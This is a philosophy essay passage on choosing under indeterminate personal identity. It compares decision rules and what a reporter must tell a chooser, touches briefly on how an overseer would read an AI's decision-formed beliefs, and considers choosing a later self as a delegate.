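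Bacon's view is convincing for the diamond in the drill, but much harder to accept for the patient whose neurons the surgeons are replacing. Many people would want to know whether she will survive even after hearing every detail of the procedure, and they aren't obviously confused. Still, asking which precise facts would change their minds is a good way to find out how much of their concern is about the word "survive".

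### What the chooser needs to hear

From the word "indeterminate", Alpha can learn that his table has more than one column, but not what the payoffs are. Suppose he could invest without giving up a party. The payoffs would be +100 and −100 for investing and 0 and −100 for rejecting. It would be just as indeterminate whether he was Omega, but he ought to invest, because investing would be better in one column and no worse in the other. A reporter that answered only "indeterminate" in both cases would leave out the payoffs that make the original choice hard and this one easy.

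| To follow this rule | The chooser needs to know |
|---|---|
| Caprice | Which option is best on each sharpening |
| Modest | How every option ranks on each sharpening |
| Randomize | Which option is best on each sharpening, and what share of them favours it |
| Worst case | The value of each option on each sharpening |
| Averaging | Those values, and a weight for each sharpening |
| Bacon's view | The precise facts, and how much they matter |

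A reporter can describe the columns, but the values have to come from the people choosing.

Williams's idea that choosing creates belief complicates matters when the chooser is an AI. Suppose the AI must act on a borderline case, picks a sharpening arbitrarily, and from then on believes that the patient is the same person. A direct translator that read this belief from the AI's internal state would correctly report "yes". An overseer would take that as new information about the patient, although only the AI had changed. An honest reporter would have to add that the belief came from a decision.

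Suppose Ana is choosing a later self as her delegate, and every possible successor is a borderline case of Ana. Her choice is easier than Alpha's in one respect, because he wants the money for himself, while she wants someone who will decide well, and that person need not be her. She can therefore follow Bacon's advice without settling whether he is right in general, and ask what each candidate remembers, what they value and how they came to value it.

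If Ana does care whether the delegate is her, the dispute between Williams and Moss affects what the delegate should do next. Suppose she picks the candidate who shares most of her memories, and so acts on a memory-based reading of "same person". On Williams's account, she should keep to that reading in later choices. But the delegate makes the next choice, and Ana's commitment would bind the delegate as a promise to oneself only if the delegate is Ana. On a time-slice theory, the delegate can start from whatever they believe and value at that point, so today's Ana would need to find out what those beliefs and values are before handing over.
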